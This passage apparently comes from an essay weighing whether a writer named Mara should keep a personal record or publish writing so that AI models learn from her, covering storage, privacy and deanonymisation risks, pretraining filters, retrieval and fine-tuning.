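RobertM thinks storage costs are manageable, except perhaps for continuous video of every screen. He considers most privacy risks manageable or overstated, but he mentions criminals using AI to attack many people at once and governments using recordings as evidence. A company that stored many people's records would be an especially attractive target. The recordings would also include Mara's friends and editors, who may not have agreed to be recorded. Public writing is also risky because, as Gwern warns, models and other methods of analysing style can identify the author of anonymous text. Essays under Mara's own name could therefore expose comments she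 made under another.

Someone who starts publishing now may also be too late to affect pretraining much. RobertM argues that new writers are behind on word count and on developing a distinctive voice, and may face stricter filtering of text published since ChatGPT appeared. But a published page can still help through search. If Mara wrote a good guide to revising a first novel, an assistant could find it for a stranger even if no model had trained on it.

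Pretraining on public writing could serve all three aims, but for someone as little known as Mara the effect on each is uncertain. Retrieval from a private record could make an assistant more useful to her now, and fine-tuning on the record could make it write more like her. Either could also let her family question an imitation of her after her death, if someone kept the record and she had allowed it. Neither would change the values of models other people use, unless a developer also trained a shared model on the record.
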